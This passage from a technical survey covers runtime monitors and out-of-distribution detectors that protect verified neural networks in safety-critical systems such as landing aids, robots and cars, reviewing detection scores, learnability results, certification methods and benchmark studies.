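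*Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing* (2025) uses this approach to warn pilots before an aircraft exceeds a safety limit. Each monitor learned from 50 simulated unsafe flights. In tests on 500 trajectories, the share of unsafe flights without a timely alert stayed below the chosen maximum.

Unsafe examples are often scarce, so many monitors calibrate on successful runs. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) uses successful runs of instruction-following robots to set a threshold for each time step, and it bounds the probability of a false alarm at any point in such a run. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) gives a similar bound. In the worked example, such a result would justify the 5% of good inputs rejected but leave the tenth unknown.

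Both kinds of bound require new runs to come from the same source as the calibration runs, which is a demanding condition for a detector meant to detect a change of source. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* also tests robots on tasks missing from the calibration data, where there is no justification for assuming this condition holds. *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025) warns that statistical methods rely on assumptions about the inputs that may fail in practice.

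A monitor may also combine predictions over several time steps. *Vision-Based Runtime Monitoring under Varying Specifications using Semantic Latent Representations* (2026) compares two designs. The first calibrates the error at each step and carries the margin through the combined formula, so it supports any formula in its language. The second predicts the combined values and calibrates those directly, but supports only formulas built from a fixed set of conditions.

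### Detection scores

The simplest score is the classifier's own confidence. A classifier computes a number zᵢ for each class, called a logit, and the softmax function converts the logits into positive shares that add up to 1:

*pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T).*

The softmax temperature T is normally 1. The detector rejects an input if the largest softmax probability for that input is below a threshold. When Cheng and colleagues gave a digit classifier 10,000 pictures of clothing, it labeled about 4,000 of them as digits with at least 0.95 confidence.

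Raising T can make the difference easier to see. If nine of ten logits are zero and the tenth is 15, the confidence is almost 1 at T = 1 and 0.94 at T = 3. If the tenth is 6, the confidence falls from 0.98 to 0.45. With T = 3 and a threshold of 0.6, Cheng and colleagues could reject much of the clothing and still accept the digits. The full method, called ODIN, also changes each input slightly to raise its confidence, because this tends to raise the confidence of familiar inputs more.

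A ReLU network's confidence can be highest on inputs far from its training data. The network consists of finitely many linear pieces, so some of them extend to infinity. As an input moves outwards through such a piece, each logit changes at a constant rate, and the gap between the largest and the others usually keeps growing. *Provably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data (Almost) for Free* (Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein, 2021) cites a proof that the gap keeps growing in almost every direction.

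The Mahalanobis distance D measures how far an input's hidden values lie from their mean, allowing for how the neurons vary together. Its square is the expression that defines a covariance ellipsoid. Take two neurons with mean 0, standard deviation 1 and a correlation of 0.9. Each of the values (2, −2) is only two standard deviations from its mean, but D is 8.9 because the neurons normally rise and fall together.

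Engineers often set such limits by assuming a bell curve, which puts 99.7% of values within three standard deviations of the mean. Cheng and colleagues recommend Chebyshev's inequality, which holds for any distribution with a finite variance. It guarantees only 88.9% within three standard deviations, and guaranteeing 99.7% requires widening the limits to about 18.

An autoencoder's reconstruction error can also serve as the score, although the two-sensor autoencoder reconstructed the impossible reading (40, 40) perfectly. Another option is the density that a generative model assigns to the input.

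With any of these scores, the engineer chooses the threshold from a finite sample, but "A lies inside X" is a claim about every input the threshold accepts. In the two-sensor example, suppose the monitor accepts an input when each reading is within three standard deviations of its mean. If readings are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the limits are about −0.37 and 1.37. The monitor will accept every valid input in any test, but it will also accept (1, 0), where f = 1 and the property f ≤ 0.2 fails.

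### Why density models can prefer unfamiliar images

Nalisnick and colleagues found that a flow model assigned a higher density to images of house numbers than to the kind of photographs it was trained on. They saw the same effect in variational autoencoders and in PixelCNNs, which generate an image one pixel at a time. They explain it partly by the means and variances of the two datasets.

A density model can assign higher density to unfamiliar data than to data that match it. Suppose a model describes each input as 3,072 independent numbers, each drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Data that match the model have an average log-density of −1.42 per number. Unfamiliar data with the same mean but a standard deviation of 0.5 average −1.04, because they lie closer to the peak. Over all 3,072 numbers, this difference makes the typical density of the unfamiliar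 data e¹¹⁵² times that of the matching data.

*Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection* (2021) expresses the general point by splitting the average log-density into two terms:

*average log-density = −(entropy of the data) − (divergence of the data from the model).*

Entropy measures how varied the data are. Unfamiliar data have a larger divergence, but if they are also much less varied, their lower entropy can more than offset it and give them a higher average likelihood than familiar data. *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models* (2019) found a clear negative correlation between an image's complexity and the density the model assigns to it. Correcting the likelihood score for complexity made it competitive with the best detectors of the time.

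*Hierarchical VAEs Know What They Don't Know* (Havtorn et al., 2021) suggests that unfamiliar images score well because they share low-level features with familiar ones. An edge or a smooth patch looks much the same on a truck as on a house number. The paper therefore proposes a score that requires an input to look familiar at every level of the model.

A better-trained model does not necessarily detect more out-of-distribution inputs. *OOD Detection with immature Models* (2025) reports that partly trained models mostly outperformed fully trained ones, especially when the content of the unfamiliar images was very different from that of the familiar ones. Training improves the fit to familiar data but does not directly lower the density the model assigns to images it never sees.

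### When detection can be learned

A detector has to recognise inputs that its training data do not contain. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) studies when this is possible. It defines detection as learnable over a family of situations if some algorithm approaches the lowest achievable error in every situation in the family as the number of in-distribution samples grows.

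Out-of-distribution detection is provably not learnable across all situations, because familiar and unfamiliar inputs may overlap. A detector that accepts everything makes no errors on familiar inputs, and one that rejects everything makes none on unfamiliar inputs, but no detector can achieve both if the two kinds overlap. The best compromise depends on how common unfamiliar inputs are, which familiar samples give no information about.

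Even if in-distribution and out-of-distribution inputs do not overlap, detection may not be learnable. Fang and colleagues show that, for detectors built from fully connected networks, detection is learnable across all such cases only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet this condition, but there are about 10¹⁸⁸⁸ possible greyscale images of 28 by 28 pixels, and learnability guarantees success only as the sample grows.

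The result is more favourable when the family contains only finitely many familiar distributions. If the input space is also bounded, detection is learnable exactly when a compatibility condition holds, meaning that for each familiar distribution, one detector is nearly optimal both on the familiar data and on every unfamiliar distribution that could accompany them. Fang and colleagues conclude that nobody should expect a detector that works everywhere.

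Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, allow any detector and let the number of samples needed vary between situations. Even then, a lack of overlap between familiar and unfamiliar inputs is not enough to make detection learnable, which disproves a conjecture by Fang and colleagues. The table shows which further assumptions help. Its last column shows whether one sample size is enough for every situation if the familiar inputs lie in a region of limited diameter.

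| Assumption, besides no overlap | Learnable | One sample size is enough |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | No |
| A minimum distance τ separates familiar from unfamiliar inputs | Yes | Yes |
| The familiar or the unfamiliar inputs have a smooth density | Yes | Yes |
| Familiar inputs fill a convex set | No, in two or more dimensions | No |
| Familiar inputs fill a convex set and have a density | Yes | No |

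Their basic procedure accepts an input only if no situation consistent with the sample could make it unfamiliar. With a minimum distance τ, it accepts every point within τ of a training sample. With a convex set, it accepts the convex hull of the samples. Both sets have known drawbacks. In high dimensions, the hull excludes almost every new input. One MNIST test image was 0.53 from its nearest training image, so τ would have to be at least 0.53 to include it.

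τ depends on inputs that nobody has collected, so an engineer can't confirm it from the training data. These theorems also concern whether inputs are familiar, and a detector that correctly identified familiar inputs would still need X to contain them.

### Proving that accepted inputs lie in X

An engineer can include the detector in the verification query. If s is the score and t the threshold, the verifier checks:

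*for every x with s(x) ≤ t, f(x) lies in Y.*

Proving the property on A makes A part of the verified set, however well or badly the detector recognises unfamiliar inputs. The box monitor at a hidden layer allows such a proof for the later layers of a network, and the autoencoder in the precondition allows one for the whole network.

The verifier must be able to handle the detector's score. Softmax is nonlinear, but linear constraints can enclose the set of accepted inputs. If the top class has a confidence of at least 0.95 at temperature T = 1, every other class has a confidence of at most 0.05, so its logit is at least ln(0.95/0.05) ≈ 2.94 below the top logit. A verifier can use these inequalities in place of the softmax condition, and the resulting proof will cover every accepted input, along with some that the detector rejects.

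A tool that computes preimages can instead enclose the accepted set A in polytopes, and a verifier then checks the property on those polytopes. Björklund and colleagues computed such an enclosure in 2.9 seconds for the two-input network with an extra output that flags unfamiliar inputs. The enclosure was about 10% larger than the accepted set. An image detector has hundreds or thousands of inputs, so enclosing its accepted set would be far harder.

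#### Certifying the score around a point

Other methods prove that a detector will reject everything near a known unfamiliar image, so an attacker can't get the image accepted by altering it slightly. Meinke and colleagues combine an ordinary classifier with a small second network, the discriminator, which estimates the probability that an input is familiar. If the discriminator's estimate is low, the combined model spreads its prediction evenly over the K classes. Its confidence on a ball around an image is therefore at most

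*1/K + (1 − 1/K) × q,*

where q is the discriminator's highest estimate anywhere in the ball. With ten classes and q = 0.1, the confidence can't exceed 0.19.

To find an upper bound on q, the method passes an interval for each pixel through the discriminator. For each weighted sum, it takes the upper limit of inputs with positive weights and the lower limit of those with negative weights. Only the discriminator needs this analysis, so the classifier can be any size. The earlier *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data* (2020) bounded the confidence of the whole classifier. Meinke and colleagues report that its method needed shallow networks and reached only 91% accuracy on CIFAR-10.

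The certificate also depends on how common the engineer expects unfamiliar images to be. Training treats half of all images as unfamiliar. If the engineer adjusts the discriminator to expect 2%, as in the worked example, the odds of "familiar" rise by a factor of 49. An estimated probability of 0.1 that an image is familiar becomes 0.84, and the limit on confidence rises from 0.19 to 0.86.

*Your Out-of-Distribution Detection Method is Not Robust!* (2022) also reports that certified detectors still performed worse than adversarially trained ones when each pixel could change by up to 8/255. The main limitation for the conditional guarantee is that each certificate only shows that one ball lies outside A. To show that A lies inside X, the certified balls would have to cover everything outside X.

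#### Testing membership of X

If X is a list of boxes or polytopes, the monitor can accept only inputs that lie in at least one of them. The accepted set A then equals X, and the system needs no OOD detector. However, it is difficult to find kinds of input for which such a list can cover most of what the network receives.

*Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* (Corsi, Kim and Fox, 2026) divides a robot's controller in two. A large model takes the camera image and the instruction and summarises them in 12 to 128 numbers between −1 and 1. A small network with two layers of 32 neurons combines this summary with readings from simple safety sensors to choose the action. The safety property must hold for every possible summary, including any produced when the large model misinterprets the image.

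A tool called ε-ProVe searches for boxes of inputs on which the small network is safe. If the current input is in one of these boxes, the robot carries out the network's action. Otherwise, a shield checks the action and replaces it if it is unsafe. The table gives the simulation results.

| Task | Volume certified | Violations without shield | Violations with shield | Task success without and with shield |
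|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving in a 2D arena | 99.4% | 0% | 0% | 100%, 100% |
| Indoor navigation, custom model | 78.9% | 1.3% | 0% | 73.1%, 71.3% |
| Indoor navigation, pretrained robot model | 91.2% | 2.7% | 0% | 80.1%, 68.2% |
| Outdoor navigation | 82.7% | 1.6% | 0% | 89.6%, 87.2% |

The pretrained model's performance fell by 12 percentage points even though the shield replaced only 1.13% of its actions, yet Corsi and colleagues describe the loss of performance as small. On a physical robot, the shield reduced collisions from 27.8% of runs to none, but with only 18 runs, the true collision rate with the shield could plausibly be as high as 15%.

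ε-ProVe's statistical certificate guarantees with 99.99% confidence that at most 0.5% of the certified volume is unsafe. If the robot visited all inputs equally often, the custom indoor model would commit a violation in at most 0.005 × 0.789 = 0.4% of steps. The bound grows in proportion to the highest concentration of visits, so it would be 39% if the robot spent 100 times the average amount of time around some inputs. An exact verifier would avoid this problem because its boxes would contain no unsafe inputs.

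The method covers only hazards that the safety sensors can measure. Corsi and colleagues give the example of a robot that should not place a glass cup near the edge of a table. Recognising the cup requires the camera, and therefore the large model.

### Several assumptions at once

A closed-loop proof usually depends on several assumptions, such as a suitable starting state and an accurate model of the motion. *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions* (Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues, 2021) gives each assumption its own monitor, which estimates the probability that the assumption holds, and combines the estimates into a single measure of confidence that the proof applies.

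Each monitor has to be calibrated, so when it outputs 0.8, its assumption should hold about 80% of the time. If the proof needs both of two assumptions, the natural way to combine their estimates is to multiply them, so 0.9 and 0.8 give 0.72. This is exact if the assumptions are independent. Even if they aren't, the true probability that both hold is between 0.7 and 0.8, provided both estimates are right for the situation at hand. The range widens quickly with more monitors. Ten estimates of 0.9 have a product of 0.35, but the true probability that all ten assumptions hold could be anywhere from 0 to 0.9.

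Calibration is an average over many situations, so errors can also build up when monitors are combined. Ruchkin and colleagues bound how much the product of the monitors' confidences can overstate the probability under several independence conditions. If each monitor's calibration error is at most 0.05, the product can be too high by up to 0.30, with the worst case at values around 0.55.

Because the proof guarantees that the modelled system is safe whenever the assumptions hold, a conservative estimate of the probability that they hold is also a conservative estimate of the probability that the system is safe. An ordinary OOD detector doesn't provide this link, since whether an image is unfamiliar doesn't determine whether there will be a collision.

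Ruchkin and colleagues tested the method on two simulated systems. In the first, an underpowered car has to climb a hill within 110 steps, and the hill is sometimes steeper than the proof assumed. In the second, an underwater vehicle has to stay between 10 and 50 metres from a pipeline, and one of its fins sometimes sticks. When the assumptions failed, the car succeeded 18% of the time and the vehicle 6%, so a failed assumption was a strong sign that the system would fail.

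In the table, "ranking" is the probability that a monitor gives a safe case a higher confidence than an unsafe one, where 0.5 is chance. "Overconfidence" is the largest amount by which stated confidence exceeds the actual rate of safety in any of ten confidence bands.

| Monitor | Car: ranking | Car: overconfidence | Vehicle: ranking | Vehicle: overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State only | 0.70 | 0.46 | 0.80 | 0.32 |
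| Motion model only | 0.67 | 0.44 | 0.66 | 0.32 |
| Product | 0.78 | 0.18 | 0.82 | 0.18 |
| Weighted average | 0.74 | 0.47 | 0.81 | 0.42 |
| Logistic regression | 0.76 | −0.02 | 0.83 | 0.14 |

The weighted average does badly because a high estimate for one assumption can offset a low estimate for the other, even though the proof needs both assumptions to hold. Logistic regression learns how to combine the estimates from data collected with both monitors running together, whereas multiplying the estimates lets engineers develop each monitor separately.

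Ruchkin and colleagues also recalibrated the monitors with a heavier penalty for overconfidence. For the underwater vehicle, the product's overconfidence fell from 0.18 to −0.08, but its average calibration error rose from 0.11 to 0.31, so it would raise many more unnecessary alarms. For the car, the overconfidence stayed at 0.18. The motion monitor became more cautious on average, but less cautious when it reported at least 90% confidence.

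## What input monitors catch and what they wrongly reject

A guarantee that relies on a monitor depends on how often the monitor accepts an input that the proof doesn't cover and how often it rejects one that the network would have handled correctly. Dario and colleagues measured similar error rates for a network that finds the runway in landing images. Their study involved no proof, so they counted the network's mistakes instead of the inputs outside X.

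### Three monitors for a runway detector

Of the 12,212 synthetic training images in the LARD runway dataset, the team kept only the 7,868 inside the approach cone of the landing ODD. They split these by runway because images of the same runway are too similar for a fair test. They trained a small version of the object detector YOLOv5 on 6,410 images of 22 runways to draw a box around the runway. They counted an image as an error if the network missed the runway, drew an extra box or placed the box too inaccurately.

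Three monitors work in sequence:

- The ODD monitor compares the aircraft's position and attitude with the ranges of the approach cone. It can't check the weather, because LARD has no weather data.
- The OOD monitor computes the image's brightness, saturation, entropy (how varied the pixels are) and number of edges. It rejects the image if any of the four is extreme compared with the training images.
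- The out-of-model-scope (OMS) monitor looks for signs that the network is making an error. It is a box monitor fitted to the values that correct detections produced near the network's output during training.

Three measures describe the result, each as a share of all test images:

| | Monitor rejects | Monitor accepts |
|---|---|---|
| Network is wrong | Safety gain | Residual hazard |
| Network is right | Availability cost | Correct output used |

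Safety gain and residual hazard add up to the error rate of the network alone.

### Results on ordinary images

The main test used 2,212 synthetic images of 79 new runways. The last column of the table, derived from the other three, gives the error rate among the images the monitors accepted.

| Monitors | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost | Errors among accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
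| None | 0% | 20.2% | 0% | 20.2% |
| ODD | 4.6% | 15.6% | 15.9% | 19.6% |
| OOD | 4.1% | 16.1% | 15.0% | 19.9% |
| OMS | 4.0% | 16.2% | 6.6% | 18.1% |
| ODD and OOD | 7.4% | 12.7% | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| ODD and OMS | 7.4% | 12.7% | 20.3% | 17.6% |
| OOD and OMS | 7.1% | 13.1% | 20.2% | 18.0% |
| All three | 9.7% | 10.5% | 31.1% | 17.7% |

Together, the three monitors caught 48% of the errors, but they also rejected 31.1% of all images even though the network was right on them. They rejected 40.8% of images in total, so random rejection at that rate would have caught 40.8% of the errors. Dario and colleagues conclude that the monitors complement each other, because their safety gains nearly add up, but monitors that rejected images at random would show the same pattern. A pilot who relied only on accepted images would still get a wrong answer for 17.7% of them.

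Only the OMS monitor clearly singled out errors. The network was wrong on 38% of the images that OMS rejected, compared with about 22% of those rejected by each of the other two monitors. The network was about as accurate outside the approach cone (78%) as inside it (80%).

The OOD monitor rejected 19% of these uncorrupted images. Dario and colleagues give 1% as an example cut-off, and cutting 1% from each end of four distributions would reject at most 8% of images that follow them. The training data has only 22 runways, so an ordinary new runway can probably look unusual.

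### Results on corrupted images

Dario and colleagues then corrupted the test images in five ways, at three strengths each. The aircraft's recorded position stayed the same, so the ODD monitor could not detect the corruption. The table shows six of the 15 cases.

| Corruption | Network wrong | OOD: residual hazard | OOD: availability cost | OMS: residual hazard | OMS: availability cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
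| Brightness, weak | 28.1% | 4.3% | 57.2% | 21.5% | 8.5% |
| Defocus blur, medium | 42.1% | 0.0% | 57.9% | 32.7% | 11.6% |
| Fog, strong | 29.3% | 1.2% | 66.6% | 21.3% | 9.0% |
| Frosted blur, medium | 38.6% | 32.7% | 13.4% | 32.6% | 10.8% |
| Gaussian noise, weak | 31.9% | 0.0% | 67.9% | 28.0% | 11.4% |
| Gaussian noise, strong | 81.6% | 0.0% | 18.4% | 76.9% | 8.5% |

The OOD monitor reduced the residual hazard to 0.5% or less in seven of the 15 cases, but in six of those it did so by rejecting at least 99.8% of the images. Dario and colleagues consider this acceptable because such corruptions are rare in practice. That is reasonable for strong noise, where the network was usually wrong. But under weak noise the network was right on 68% of images, and the aircraft would lose almost all of those correct outputs.

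Medium frosted blur nearly doubled the network's error rate, but the OOD monitor rejected the same share of images as before, 19%. The blur probably changed the four image properties too little to trigger more rejections. The OMS monitor missed 94% of the errors under strong noise. It relies on the network's internal values, which the noise also disturbs, so Dario and colleagues recommend filtering out unfamiliar images first. They conclude that the monitored system's availability is still too low for safety-critical use.

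### From single images to whole journeys

*Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues, 2022) defines the three measures by what happens to the system after each prediction. Safety gain is the improvement in safety from the monitor, residual hazard is the remaining gap to a perfect network, and availability cost is the loss of progress on the mission. Counting right and wrong images simplifies this by treating every error as equally serious.

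Their simulated car shows that this simplification can hide both accidents and lost driving time. The car brakes when its network detects a pedestrian in its path, and also when a monitor detects low contrast or an implausible jump in the network's detections. The team ran 53 simulations with various image faults. Measured image by image, the monitor looked good, with a safety gain of 18.7%, a residual hazard of 6.0% and an availability cost of 6.5%. But 15% of the journeys would have ended in an accident without the monitor, and it prevented only half of these accidents. The car also lost 80% of its driving time, because a single false alarm stopped it for the rest of the run.

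Rejecting a good input can also be dangerous. In another test, a drone had to choose an emergency landing area, and a monitor could veto each candidate. If the monitor rejected them all, the drone stopped its motors and opened a parachute wherever it was. The monitor sometimes made the landing less safe by rejecting good areas.

### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong outputs

*Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) argues that OOD detectors target the wrong set of inputs. Because a network can be right on unfamiliar inputs and wrong on familiar ones, a detector can reduce availability by rejecting inputs the network handles correctly and still let errors through.

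The boundary between familiar and unfamiliar inputs is also arbitrary. In one experiment, brightening CIFAR-10 test images by factors of 2, 3 and 4 reduced a classifier's accuracy from 94% to 80%, 55% and 38%. These figures don't determine where "out of distribution" begins. The set of inputs that a given network gets wrong does have a definite boundary, although engineers need labelled data to test whether an input belongs to that set.

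To measure how well detecting unfamiliar images catches a network's errors, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues simulated a perfect out-of-distribution (OOD) detector, using the known origin of each image. They tested it with two networks on 27 sets of unfamiliar images. Some sets contained new kinds of object, which the network can't classify correctly. In most tests with these sets, even a perfect detector missed more than 7% of the network's errors, because the network also made mistakes on familiar images. When the unfamiliar images were blurred, brightened or altered by an attacker, the detector missed more errors and also rejected many images that the network classified correctly.

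The ranking of real detectors also changed with the task. Of the six the team compared, the hidden-layer box monitor of Henzinger and colleagues caught the largest share of network errors but did not stand out at detecting unfamiliar images. An engineer who chose a monitor from OOD results alone could easily pick the wrong one.

### Predicting safety violations directly

Even a wrong output does not always cause an accident. *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios* (Lin, Dutta and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a small network that balances a pole on a cart. Changing the gravity or the pole's length or mass often made the cart move very differently than in training, but the pole stayed up in many of these cases. The paper therefore proposes predicting whether the system is about to break a safety rule, whatever its inputs look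 like.

Their monitor predicts the next five positions of a car from the last five and calculates the smallest margin by which the car will clear any obstacle. It raises an alarm if this predicted margin is smaller than an allowance for prediction error. A method called adaptive conformal prediction sets the allowance so that it is large enough a chosen share of the time. The allowance depends on a tolerated error rate δₜ, which changes after each step:

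*δₜ₊₁ = δₜ + γ(δ − eₜ).*

Here δ is the target long-run failure rate, γ sets the speed of adjustment, and eₜ is 1 if the latest allowance was too small and 0 otherwise. With δ = 0.1 and γ = 0.005, each failure lowers the tolerated rate by 0.0045, which tends to enlarge the allowance, and each success raises it by 0.0005. Over T steps, the allowance is large enough on at least a fraction 0.9 − 21/T of them, even if the inputs change completely. For a run of 200 steps, the longest in the first experiment, that guarantees only about 80%. The guarantee is also an average over time, so the failures may all occur at sharp corners, where a warning matters most.

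The table shows results for two simulated cars under unfamiliar conditions. "Caught" is the share of violations that the monitor predicted, and "correct alarms" is the share of its alarms that were followed by a violation. The last two columns show results after the prediction model was trained further on examples it had predicted badly.

| Condition | Caught | Correct alarms | Caught, retrained | Correct alarms, retrained |
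|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five distance readings missing | 56% | 92% | 94% | 76% |
| Strong noise in distance readings | 96% | 61% | 98% | 79% |
| Five other cars instead of one | 97% | 54% | 98% | 59% |

Retraining made the largest difference when readings were missing, but it requires data from the new condition, so the first car to lose five readings would have only the 56% monitor. Lin and colleagues also assume that the monitor knows the car's state and the position of every obstacle without error. An aircraft that uses a camera to find its position relative to the runway does not have this information, so its monitor would need another source for it.

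### Why the proof's assumption still needs a check

The objection to OOD detection is weaker when a monitor protects a proof, because a proof over X does not apply to an input outside X, even if the network is right on it. Dario and colleagues could count good images among the rejected ones because they had the true position of the runway in each, which nobody has in flight. Cheng and colleagues point out that a perception system can't compare its output with the truth while running, so engineers have to infer errors indirectly, for example from a second sensor or from sudden changes between images.

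The network was right on 78% of images outside the approach cone, but the crew could not tell which images it had got right. If a proof covered only the cone, and a monitor accepted images from outside it, the crew would be relying on a 78% success rate for those images instead of a proved property. Ruchkin and colleagues note that it is rarely feasible to re-verify the system for new circumstances while it is operating.

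This argument supports only monitors that check the assumption made in the proof. Nobody has proved anything on a set defined by the four image properties in the runway study, so the usual objection applies in full to that monitor. If a monitor that does check membership of X greatly reduces availability, that suggests the engineer should try to prove the property on a larger set.

An error monitor can still be useful alongside a check on the assumption, because the proved property is usually narrower than full correctness. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) reports that EASA's guidance distinguishes between monitoring a network's inputs, its outputs and its internal representation of the situation. To monitor the internal representation, the paper proposes rejecting an image if the network's internal values lack the meaningful features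 that its predictions normally rely on.

### How test data flatter a detector

Early tests often compared very different kinds of image, such as digits and clothing. The digit classifier failed even this easy test, because it was highly confident about some 4,000 clothing pictures. Current detectors do far better on easy comparisons, but their results on harder ones are much worse.

The standard benchmark, OpenOOD, separates "near" from "far" unfamiliar data. For a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (2026) lists CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 other classes, among the near data and handwritten digits among the far data. A common measure is the share of unfamiliar images that the detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of familiar ones. *AOE* (2026) reports that a detector using plain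 softmax confidence on CIFAR-10 accepts 48% of near images and 32% of far images at that setting.

A detector can look perfect if a paper reports results on only one set of unfamiliar images. *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026) tests a detector that compares images with written descriptions. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar data, it accepted 0.00% of handwritten digits but 37% of CIFAR-100 images.

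Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026), in *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, built a harder test from labelling mistakes in ImageNet. They found 655 images in its validation set that show none of its 1,000 classes, such as a tropical fish labelled as an electric ray. They tested one strong classifier with 21 detectors on several sets of unfamiliar images. The best detector for each set accepted 1.2% of plant pictures, 16.9% of NINCO, a set checked for hidden ImageNet classes, and 65.0% of the 655 ImageNet images. These rates are optimistic because an engineer has to choose one detector before knowing what inputs will arrive. If 2% of a system's inputs were outside X and resembled one of these sets, the bound on the probability of using a violating output would range from 0.02% to 1.3%, depending on the set.

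Every realistic combination of model and detector accepted at least 51% of the new images. One model accepted only 6% when Rozumnyi and colleagues gave it the correct names of the unfamiliar objects, but engineers rarely have such a list. Human labellers had already confused these images with ImageNet classes, so the 65% figure comes from unusually difficult cases and may overstate the rate in ordinary use.

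Testing a detector on the same unfamiliar dataset it was fitted to can also inflate its results. Researchers usually hold back some images for the test, which rules out memorising individual images. Lee and Kang (2026), in *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty*, held back whole datasets instead. They report the percentage probability that a detector ranks a random unfamiliar image as less familiar than a random familiar one, so 50 is chance.

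| Detector | ImageNet: same dataset | ImageNet: new dataset | CIFAR-100: same dataset | CIFAR-100: new dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fitting to unfamiliar data | 89.13 | 89.13 | 80.84 | 80.84 |
| One constant, tuned on a separate validation dataset | 89.40 | 89.41 | 80.74 | 80.73 |
| Linear detector fitted to hidden values | 98.91 | 91.65 | 94.51 | 74.70 |

On CIFAR-100, the fitted detector looked much better than the unfitted one, but it did worse on a new dataset. It had largely learned to recognise one particular collection of images. For linear detectors, Lee and Kang derive the size of the effect as

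*‖Δ‖(1 − cos θ),*

where Δ is the displacement of the unfamiliar dataset's average from that of the familiar data, and θ is the angle between Δ and the average displacement of the other unfamiliar datasets. If every unfamiliar dataset lay in the same direction, θ would be zero and the result would carry over to new ones. Tuning a single constant on a separate dataset caused no noticeable inflation.

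*ICONIC-444* (2026) warns that the training data of large pretrained models may include images similar to the test data, so supposedly unfamiliar images may not be new to these models.

Even a better benchmark would not give an engineer the detection rate in service. *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (2022) argues that engineers can measure a detector's false alarms and compare detectors, but can't establish an absolute detection rate, because nobody has a representative sample of everything outside the intended scope. The paper makes an exception for simple checks with a known target. Suppose half of all out-of-scope use of a driving system intended only for Germany happens outside the country, and a location check detects 99% of those cases. That check alone detects 0.5 × 0.99 = 49.5% of out-of-scope use, and engineers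 can estimate both factors from existing data and expert opinion.
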